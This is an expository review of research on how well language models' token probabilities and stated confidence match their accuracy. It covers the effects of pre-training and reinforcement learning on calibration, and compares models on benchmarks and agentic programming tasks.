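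The probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters in multiple-choice questions can be well calibrated. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models from Anthropic with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, provided the prompt listed the options with their letters. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

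However, both accuracy and calibration got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". With ordinary options, a model only has to compare the listed answers. The new option required it to judge whether any of them was right, which is closer to what a patient needs when asking a question without listed options.

### The probability of a whole answer

A written answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has many tokens, and its probability is the product of theirs, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

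$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as an answer gets longer. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), the average answer length ranged from 286 to 2,403 tokens across datasets. If every token had a probability of 99%, a 286-token answer would have a probability of about 6%, and a 2,403-token answer about 3 in 100 billion.

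One method is meant to discount harmless choices of wording. A second model sorts the likely alternatives to each token into those that keep the meaning and those that contradict it. The method uses this sorting to adjust each token's confidence, then multiplies the adjusted confidences together. In tests, the scores still fell towards zero on long answers, whether or not the answers were correct.

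Length normalization replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x)^{1/T} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

Normalizing for length makes long and short answers comparable, but routine words can then hide a doubtful one. In a ten-token instruction about a medicine, for example, the dose might have a probability of 40% and each of the other nine tokens 99%. The product of these probabilities is 37%, but the normalized score is 90%. If the model adds twenty tokens of polite advice at 99% each, the normalized score rises to 96%, although the dose is as doubtful as before. This is probably why Alves and Vermeersch got better discrimination when they averaged over the answer field alone.

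Neither score is the probability that the answer's claim is true, because a model can split its probability among several wordings of the same claim. A model asked who the first US president was might give "Washington" a probability of 40%, "George Washington" 35% and "It was George Washington" 15%. Together these put 90% on the same claim, but no single wording gets more than 40%. Kadavath and colleagues gave a similar example to explain why they wouldn't expect calibrated probabilities unless the model could see the answer options. Adding up the probabilities of different wordings requires a way to group answers by meaning, which sample agreement also requires.

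Even the total probability of all wordings of a claim would only be the probability that the model makes the claim, not the probability that it is true. A model may repeat a medical myth with high probability in every wording if the myth is common enough in the training text. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also distinguishes the likelihood of a text from the probability that it is correct.

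### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues avoided the wording problem with a method they called P(True). The model first answers a question. It then receives a new prompt containing the question, the proposed answer, and an instruction to label the answer (A) True or (B) False. The probability the model assigns to "(A)" is the confidence estimate. Because the prompt already contains the claim, the number of other ways the model could have phrased it no longer matters.

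They tried this on trivia, arithmetic, maths word problems, missing-word questions and Python programming. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty examples made it reasonably well calibrated, but helped less with separating correct answers from incorrect ones. On short answers, showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall.

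Xie and colleagues used a simpler prompt with no examples, "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No", and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". On trivia and maths problems, their five models had AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.86. Calibration varied much more, with ECEs from 0.03 to 0.41.

Müller and colleagues tested instruction-tuned and reasoning models on long answers to science and maths questions, and found no meaningful relationship between P(True) and correctness. Many models gave nearly every answer a P(True) close to 100%.

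Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of score. Müller and colleagues judged the methods mainly by calibration plots and did not use AUROC. A plot with ten bins puts 99.0% and 99.9% in the same bin, but AUROC depends on which is higher. Müller and colleagues also argue that no later correction can recover the information once the probabilities have collapsed. That is true only if the ranking is lost too, and the results from Xie and colleagues suggest that it often isn't.

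P(True) also depends on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models each of the four options of MMLU questions, either in the assistant's earlier reply or in the user's message. P(True) for the same option was on average 16 percentage points higher when it appeared in the assistant's reply.

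Moving the answer to the user's message lowered ECE by about 0.10 on average, without retraining. But three quarters of the answers in this test were wrong by design, so anything that lowered confidence in all the answers would have lowered ECE. The benefit could be smaller for a model that is usually right.

### Why pre-training favours calibration

Pre-training minimises log loss, the logarithmic scoring rule applied to each token. Suppose a certain kind of passage in the training text continues with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A model that gives "yes" a probability of $p$ has an average loss of

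$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. The loss is 0.61 there and 0.91 at $p = 0.945$, so training pushes an overconfident model back towards 70%.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a more general argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Suppose a model is overconfident, as a group, about the responses to which it gives more than some threshold probability. Multiplying those probabilities by the same factor, slightly below 1, and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1 would lower the loss. A network that can represent this simple adjustment should already have learned it in training. The argument covers only one threshold, so it guarantees less than a low ECE would.

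*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extends the prediction to fine-tuning on example answers, which uses the same loss. It doesn't predict that models trained by reinforcement learning or on preferences will be calibrated, but it doesn't rule this out.

Log loss rewards a model for matching its training text, whether or not that text is true. If 70% of the relevant passages repeat a false belief, the model scores best by giving that belief a probability of 70%. Good calibration on exam questions therefore also depends on training text that usually pairs such questions with correct answers.

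### How rewards sharpen the distribution

Reinforcement learning replaces log loss with a reward. In RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model's distribution over answers, $\pi$ is the new one, and $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The distribution that maximises this expression is

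$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

so each new probability is proportional to the old one times $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer 70% and the only alternative 30% on many similar questions, and the first answer is right on 70% of them. The reward for the first answer is always higher by 1, perhaps because it sounds more plausible to the people who compare answers. With $\beta = 0.5$, its odds rise by a factor of $e^2$:

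$$\frac{0.7 \times e^2}{0.7 \times e^2 + 0.3} \approx 0.945$$

The model now gives that answer 94.5%, but the answer is still right on only 70% of the questions. A model that was perfectly calibrated has become overconfident by almost 25 percentage points. With $\beta = 1$ the new probability would be 86%, and with $\beta = 0.25$ it would be 99%. (Real training only approximates this optimum.)

Rewarding correct answers does not remove the problem. In the same example, the first answer would earn an average reward of 0.7 and the alternative 0.3. With $\beta = 0.5$, the 0.4 difference raises the first answer's probability to 84%, and with no penalty it would rise to 100%. This sharpening increases the average reward because the model samples the less likely answer less often. It would be right 58% of the time at 70/30 and about 68% at 94.5/5.5.

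*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that maximising expected reward can in practice put most of the probability on single outputs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to check whether an answer to a maths or coding problem is correct. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that this training makes models overconfident in wrong answers, and argue that the updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration.

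Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. If each pair records only one verdict, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, even when 40% of people would have chosen the other answer. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call the result preference collapse. They argue that it carries over to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter. Another proposed cause is that reward models give higher scores to confident wording.

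### What happened to open-weight models

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, using the probabilities of the option letters. Instruction tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised average ECE from 0.06 to 0.19. Adding the chat template, the formatting that marks the user's and assistant's turns, raised ECE further to 0.22, so most of the harm to calibration came from the training.

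The increase varied widely. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B. The paper describes these figures as covering all four options, as OpenAI's did. That seems unlikely, because a model with Gemma's 58% accuracy would have an ECE of only 0.21 over all options even if it gave every chosen letter 100% probability. The figures look more like errors on the chosen answers, so comparing them directly with OpenAI's 0.074 would be unfair to these models.

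Müller and colleagues repeated OpenAI's letter test on models from five developers, using four sets of questions. Instruction-tuned models mostly put nearly all their probability on one letter, though Mistral's models were the main exception. Among reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, gpt-oss and Magistral also put nearly all their probability on one letter, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were about as well calibrated as base models, or better.

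They suggest that the developers' training methods explain the difference, but acknowledge that they could not test this. Magistral is also made by Mistral, so the developer alone can't explain it. The reasoning that the models write before answering may matter more. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options in their reasoning, while the other two settled on one early. Once a model has concluded in its reasoning that the answer is B, a high probability for the letter B mostly shows that it is following that conclusion.

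That could also explain why results for Qwen3 conflict. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the 4-billion-parameter version for a letter straight away and found that its ECE rose from 0.04 before instruction tuning to 0.24 after.

The information in the probabilities can survive sharpening. Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model looked very badly calibrated, but that dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. They warned that such a simple correction might not work after more intensive training.

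### Repairing calibration with more supervised training

If log loss encourages calibration, more training with log loss might restore it. Xiao and colleagues tested this on four open-weight models that had been through RLHF or DPO. They trained each model to predict the correct letter for 3,000 questions from MMLU and two other sets, one of them medical, and called this calibration-aware fine-tuning. They then tested the models on 2,000 more questions from the same sets and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in training.

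| Model | ECE before, same sets | ECE after, same sets | ECE before, ARC-Challenge | ECE after, ARC-Challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.042 |

Accuracy rose in every case, by between 1.4 and 9.4 percentage points, and the models did about as well as before on tests of which answers people or other models prefer. The improvement on ARC-Challenge is more convincing than the other half of the table because it shows that the models had not just learned patterns in the training questions. Still, dividing the logits by a fitted constant, which takes much less compute, did slightly better on ARC-Challenge for two of the four models.

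Xiao and colleagues chose these models because they were badly calibrated, so the starting figures are not typical. The team left out the official Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent in their tests. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.17 for the instruction-tuned version of that model, so the two teams may have tested different versions.

The paper also proposes that a model can become too accurate to be perfectly calibrated. This is hard to accept as a general limit, because any model that always reports a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has an ECE of 0. The claim makes more sense as a limit on what a particular network can learn by itself.

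Xie and colleagues compared training methods by applying each to a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using the same data. The methods were supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
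| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly did best. For maths and trivia, the researchers trained the model on its own correct solutions rather than the ones supplied with the datasets. Training on the supplied maths solutions cut the model's accuracy on those problems from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on its own solutions raised it to 94.6%.

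The evidence that reinforcement learning does harm is much weaker here. According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but GRPO hardly changed AUROC and improved ECE. DPO lowered AUROC but also improved ECE. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECEs to higher accuracy. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment could not show how reinforcement learning affects a well-calibrated model. Xie and colleagues also argue that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method, causes overconfidence, but they did not test it.

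The repair made the confidence scores more useful. The researchers had the model look up documents for a trivia question whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. For the starting model, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%, because few scores lay between those values. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the model looked up 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up all of them. These tests used the same benchmarks as the training, so they don't show whether the repair would work on unfamiliar questions.

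### When GRPO rewards overconfidence

GRPO is widely used to train reasoning models. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The standard version subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that this division can drive predictions towards 0 or 1 even when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

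In the experiments, the model writes a probability for a random event and receives a logarithmic score for it. Reporting the true probability should therefore give the highest average score.

Suppose an event happens 70% of the time and a group contains two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9. The 0.9 prediction scores 0.25 higher than the other when the event happens and 1.10 lower when it doesn't. On average it scores 0.15 lower, so training should favour 0.7. But in a group of two, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation always gives the better prediction +1 and the worse one −1, which removes the larger penalty for a confident miss. The 0.9 prediction now gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, for an average of +0.4.

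Larger groups reduce the effect but don't remove it. Bereket and Leskovec show that once predictions cluster above 0.5, rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by that variation shrinks the penalties that should discourage overconfidence.

They tested this first on a minimal simulated model that had to learn the probabilities of 20 kinds of event. Standard GRPO pushed its predictions to the lowest or highest value allowed, which gave an ECE of 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether switching down a gene would strongly affect a cell. ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while accuracy was almost the same. PPO also gave well-calibrated predictions in both tests.

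This result can be reconciled with the claim by Xie and colleagues about PPO because their argument concerns rewards for good answers, whereas Bereket and Leskovec rewarded accurate probabilities. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce good calibration if the reward is a proper scoring rule and the algorithm does not distort that reward.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to events with more than two possible outcomes. It shows that the division can then flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes, as well as sharpen them. In the paper's tests on forecasting questions, the division made the probability scores worse but left the accuracy of the top prediction largely unchanged.

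Both studies concern probabilities that the model writes as text. They don't show that the same division caused the extreme letter probabilities in other models, which were usually rewarded for correct or preferred answers.

### Who can read the probabilities

Users of a commercial model can read only the token probabilities that the provider's interface returns. Xie and colleagues list missing probabilities in some interfaces as a limitation of their method. Providers can change what they return from one model to the next, so developers have to check the current documentation for the exact model.

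Partial access to token probabilities may be enough. Xie and colleagues needed only the 20 most probable tokens at the first position of the reply, and set the probability of "Yes" or "No" to zero if it was not among them. An interface that returns only the probability of the token the model wrote is less useful, because the developer can't compare "Yes" with "No".

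## Confidence stated in words or numbers

Users can ask a language model how sure it is without access to its token probabilities. This matters more as providers stop returning those probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google's Gemini stopped with version 3.1 Pro. But stated confidence is text the model writes, and nothing forces it to match how often the model is right.

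### How to ask for it

The simplest method is to request a number along with the answer. A developer might add this instruction to a multiple-choice question:

> Give the letter of the best answer and the probability, from 0 to 100, that it is right. Reply in JSON with the keys "answer" and "probability".

JSON is a standard format that programs can read. If the model replies `{"answer": "C", "probability": 80}`, a program records the answer as C and the confidence as 0.80. If the correct answer is B, the squared error for the Brier score is 0.64.

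Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried the main ways of asking a model for its confidence. They asked the model for up to four guesses with a probability for each, and took the guess it rated most probable as the answer. They also replaced the numbers with a verbal scale from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". In other prompts, they let the model answer first and asked for its confidence in a second message.

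Researchers also have to decide what to do with unusable replies. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse hard questions look better. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) left out replies they couldn't read and 54 in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe". They then kept only the questions to which every model had given a usable answer, which cut one set of law-school admission questions from 230 to 86. If models more often fail to answer hard questions, the remaining 86 are easier than the original set.

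### Why the number need not match the token probabilities

A model writes a confidence figure such as "80" the same way it writes any other text. Suppose it answers a question with the letter C, which had a token probability of 99%. It then writes "80" as its confidence, which had a probability of 55%, compared with 30% for "85" and 15% for "90". The 99% and 55% are the probabilities of writing "C" and "80". Only the 80 is an estimate of how likely C is to be correct, and no fixed step in the computation derives it from the other two figures.

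Training shapes the number instead. Pre-training teaches a model to write the confidence figures that people would write in a similar place, and people like round numbers. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% from reasoning models. Post-training may then favour figures that sound sure. (Researchers are still investigating how a model arrives at its figure internally.)

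A small model's stated confidence can be almost useless even when its token probabilities are informative. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) put 1,000 trivia questions to Google's Gemma 3 4B. The model answered 57% correctly but stated close to the maximum confidence 98% of the time. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance. The entropy of its first-token distribution, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens, had an AUROC of 0.70.

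The confidences a model states for competing answers also fail to add up to 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked six open-weight models how confident they were in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question, one at a time. Exactly one option is correct, so the four confidences should total 100%. When each option was presented as the model's own earlier answer, the average total was between about 200% and 315%, depending on how the models were asked. Token probabilities for the four letters cannot total more than 100%.

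### Early results

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned a language model to write its own probability of being correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that these probabilities tracked the model's accuracy well. The work showed that a model could learn to state its confidence, but it did not establish whether commercial assistants could do so without special training.

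Tian and colleagues found that they often could. They tested five assistants on trivia (TriviaQA), school science (SciQ) and questions designed to trigger common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table gives GPT-4's ECE for several methods.

| Source of GPT-4's confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of ten sampled answers that agreed | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
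| One guess with a probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Verbal scale, valued by a survey of people | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Verbal scale, valued by GPT-4's measured accuracy | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

(Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as using squared gaps, so these figures are best compared with one another and not with those of other studies.)

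Many of the commercial models did not return token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues asked each question ten times and used the frequency of the most common answer as an estimate of its probability. In effect, they compared stated confidence with agreement among samples, though later papers often cite this work as showing that stated confidence beats the token probabilities of models trained with RLHF. Ten samples give a coarse estimate, but using twenty did not noticeably improve ChatGPT's calibration.

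Asking for four guesses instead of one greatly improved GPT-4's calibration on science questions, but it didn't help identify the wrong answers. Tian and colleagues measured how accuracy rises as the least confident answers are dropped. GPT-4's score on that measure fell slightly with four guesses, from 0.843 to 0.815. The extra guesses seem to have lowered its confidence in general rather than specifically on its mistakes.

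The calibration of GPT-4's verbal confidence depended on how its phrases were converted into probabilities. When Tian and colleagues gave each phrase the probability that 123 survey respondents attached to it, the ECE on science questions was 0.148. It fell to 0.028 when they instead gave each phrase the accuracy that GPT-4 achieved when it used that phrase on other questions. GPT-4 therefore used the phrases fairly consistently, but a reader who took them in their usual sense would have misjudged its accuracy.

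The benefits also varied between models and prompts. On science questions, both Claude models' stated confidence was worse calibrated than sampling when they gave one guess and better when they gave four. With four guesses, the ECE fell to 0.048 for Claude 2 and 0.151 for Claude 1. ChatGPT's ECE on trivia was 0.068 when it gave one guess and a probability together, but 0.131 when it gave the probability in a second message. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer did not improve calibration.

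In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), Xiong and colleagues found that models were overconfident because their stated confidence clustered at high values. They suggested that the models were imitating the way people express confidence. They also found that more capable models tended to be better calibrated. These findings are compatible with those of Tian and colleagues, since stated confidence can be better calibrated than the alternative and still be poorly calibrated, as GPT-4's was on TruthfulQA.

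### Fifteen models and one volunteer

The more recent *Confidence Bench* has 200 questions, split equally among physical puzzles, multi-step calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts about the world that a model could not know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

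The difference of 0.002 means little, because the two models' scores varied by more than that between runs. The volunteer had the best ECE, 0.053, but got only 70.5% of the questions right, fewer than either model. If the volunteer had given the same answers but always stated 70.5% confidence, the Brier score would have been 0.208. The volunteer's actual confidence ratings improved on that baseline by 0.103, compared with improvements of 0.079 for Claude and 0.040 for Gemini over their own baselines. On this measure, the volunteer was better than any of the models at judging which answers were right.

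One person is a very small sample, though, and the paper's figures for that person do not quite agree. The volunteer's accuracy was 88% on calculations, 92% on puzzles, 56% on words from books and 28% on unknowable facts. With 50 questions in each group, these average 66%, but the paper gives an overall accuracy of 70.5%.

Five models scored worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875. A model that states 25% every time gets that score only if a quarter of its answers are right. One that stated 25% each time but answered 76% of the questions correctly would be badly underconfident and score 0.44.

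Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. Nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or above 80%, and its accuracy hardly rose with its confidence. It was overconfident on puzzles and on words from books, but slightly underconfident on unknowable facts.

Many of the better models were also underconfident on the unknowable questions, stating about 25% but guessing correctly more often than that. One person wrote all the questions and wrong options, which may explain part of this. For example, if a kiosk's true colour is common and the alternatives are unusual, a model can do better than chance without knowing the kiosk. The questions are private, so outsiders can't check this. They are also all multiple-choice and in English, and the main score rewards accuracy as well as good confidence estimates.

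### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but the gap varied by question set. The models were overconfident on logic questions from the law-school test, where they got 59% right, and nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Psychologists have documented the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

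These tests differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues wrote LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age.

They could calculate the true probability from US government life tables. For a guess of age $k$ and an allowed error of $r$ years, it is

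$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i \, q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the probability that the person lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability that someone of that age dies before the next birthday. LifeEval can therefore compare each stated confidence with a known probability, instead of a verdict of right or wrong.

On the hardest questions, at 1 year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. On the easiest, at 20 years, stated confidence averaged 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 percentage points between the two, but stated confidence rose by only 46. When confidence responds too weakly to difficulty, a model tends to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

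This makes it harder to tell whether models are improving. A model that always states 85% confidence is overconfident by 25 points on a test where it gets 60% right. If its successor also always states 85% but gets 90% right, the successor is underconfident by 5 points. The calibration error has fallen from 25 points to 5, but neither model's stated confidence helps identify which answers are wrong.

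Reasoning models did much better than chat models on LifeEval. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for chat models, and their stated confidence correlated at 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, stated almost the same confidence no matter how wide the allowed error was.

The chat group included older and smaller models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 make a closer comparison, because DeepSeek built R1, a reasoning model, on the same base model as V3. R1's ECE was 0.031 and V3's was 0.124. But LifeEval suits reasoning models unusually well, because a model can calculate the right confidence from death rates, whereas it has no similar way to calculate its confidence in a partly learned fact such as a drug interaction. The life tables may even have been in the training data.

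### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

The position of an answer in a conversation can greatly change a model's stated confidence in it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that P(True) rose by 16 percentage points when an answer appeared in the assistant's reply instead of the user's message. In the same experiment, confidence stated as a percentage rose by 18 points on average, and ratings on a seven-step verbal scale, which the researchers converted to numbers, rose by 27.

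The answers were identical in both positions, so the difference in confidence can't reflect how likely they were to be correct. The model had not necessarily chosen the answers either. The researchers suggest that a model treats an answer's appearance in its own reply as evidence that the answer is correct. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers.

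The size of the effect varied widely between models. Stated percentages rose by 35 points for Qwen3 30B but by only 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, stated percentages rose by 11 points and verbal ratings by 22. On maths word problems, stated percentages also rose, by an average of 10 points across the open-weight models.

These results also weaken the case for stated confidence over token probabilities. When the answer was in the assistant's reply, the six instruction-tuned models had an average ECE of 0.61 for stated percentages and 0.29 for P(True), which uses token probabilities. Their base versions averaged 0.39 for percentages, so instruction tuning worsened the calibration of stated percentages too. Three quarters of the answers were wrong by design, so a model that states high confidence in everything does very badly on this test. Even so,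 the advantage of stated confidence that Tian and colleagues found in 2023 does not hold for every model and every test.

Asking about an answer in a fresh conversation, as if someone else had proposed it, should give a less inflated estimate of confidence. Typing "How sure are you?" right after receiving an answer recreates the setup that inflated confidence in these tests.

### Predicting success on longer tasks

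Developers increasingly use models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps by running programs, searching files and reading the output. A useful confidence estimate would help the user decide whether to start such a task, stop it partway or check the result.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't.

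The researchers then offered each model a series of nine programming contracts, each paying \$1 for success and costing \$1 for failure, and chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. If a model puts its chance of success at 75%, its expected earnings are 50 cents per contract, but if it accepts every contract it will actually earn nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high, staying above 50% on average even after the models had seen their own failures. Some models, including several versions of Claude Sonnet, earned more over the series, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts.

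In a third experiment, ten models worked on 500 longer software repairs and gave a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the first step. The reasoning models were no better than the others.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested newer models on 100 harder repairs. A separate agent running on the same model examined the work and estimated the chance of success at three points during the task and again when the repair was complete.

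| Model | Repairs that worked | Estimate at 25% of steps | At 50% | At 75% | After completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell during the work and rose again once the repair was finished, but neither change did much to distinguish repairs that worked from those that failed. The estimates made during the work were nearly the same for both groups, and the final estimates had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made before the work began had slightly higher AUROCs, between 0.53 and 0.64, but with 100 tasks the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the model from how hard the task is.

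The falling estimates seem to conflict with the rising overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues saw in Claude Sonnet models. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent watching it. Asking the model doing the work might inflate its confidence, just as presenting an answer as the model's own does. However, Kaddour and colleagues found that models did not consistently favor their own finished work. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates were 23 points higher for its own repairs than for other models' repairs, whereas Gemini 3 Pro's were 19 points higher for GPT's repairs than for its own.

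Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced overconfidence. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The instruction lowered GPT's estimates equally for good and bad repairs, so it didn't help distinguish between them. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points for failed repairs and 8 for successful ones, which would make them better at distinguishing the two, but the sample was too small to be sure.

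The newest and hardest test uses unsolved mathematics problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that combines geometry and calculus. They told it to include only those it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. They then removed those that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, which left 87.

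The model's average stated probability was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only nine problems, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% for every problem. Yet the AUROC was 0.71. The model solved 3 of the 61 problems to which it gave less than 70%, and 6 of the 26 to which it gave 70% or more. A mathematician could have used the stated probabilities to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

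The way the model chose the problems probably makes it look more overconfident than it is. If its estimates contain random errors, a list restricted to estimates above 50% will include many problems it overrated and leave out ones it underrated. The AUROC is also uncertain because it is based on nine successes, some of them closely related. Even so, a user who asks a model which problems it can solve would receive a list with the same bias.

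### Whether newer models do better

The best evidence of improvement comes from comparing successive models on the same questions. Because Brier scores also reflect accuracy, the table compares each model's score in *Confidence Bench* with the score it would have had by always stating its overall accuracy. (The results are approximate for the GPT-5 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused some questions.)

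| Model | Brier score | Score with constant confidence | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.029 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.041 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 0.212 | −0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.047 |
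| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.062 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.062 |

The confidence estimates of Claude Opus and Gemini Pro both improved from one version to the next by more than the models' gains in accuracy explain. Barkan and colleagues also found that overconfidence on short programming tasks fell steadily across Claude models, but they saw no such trend for GPT or Llama. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shows that a recent model does not necessarily estimate its confidence well.

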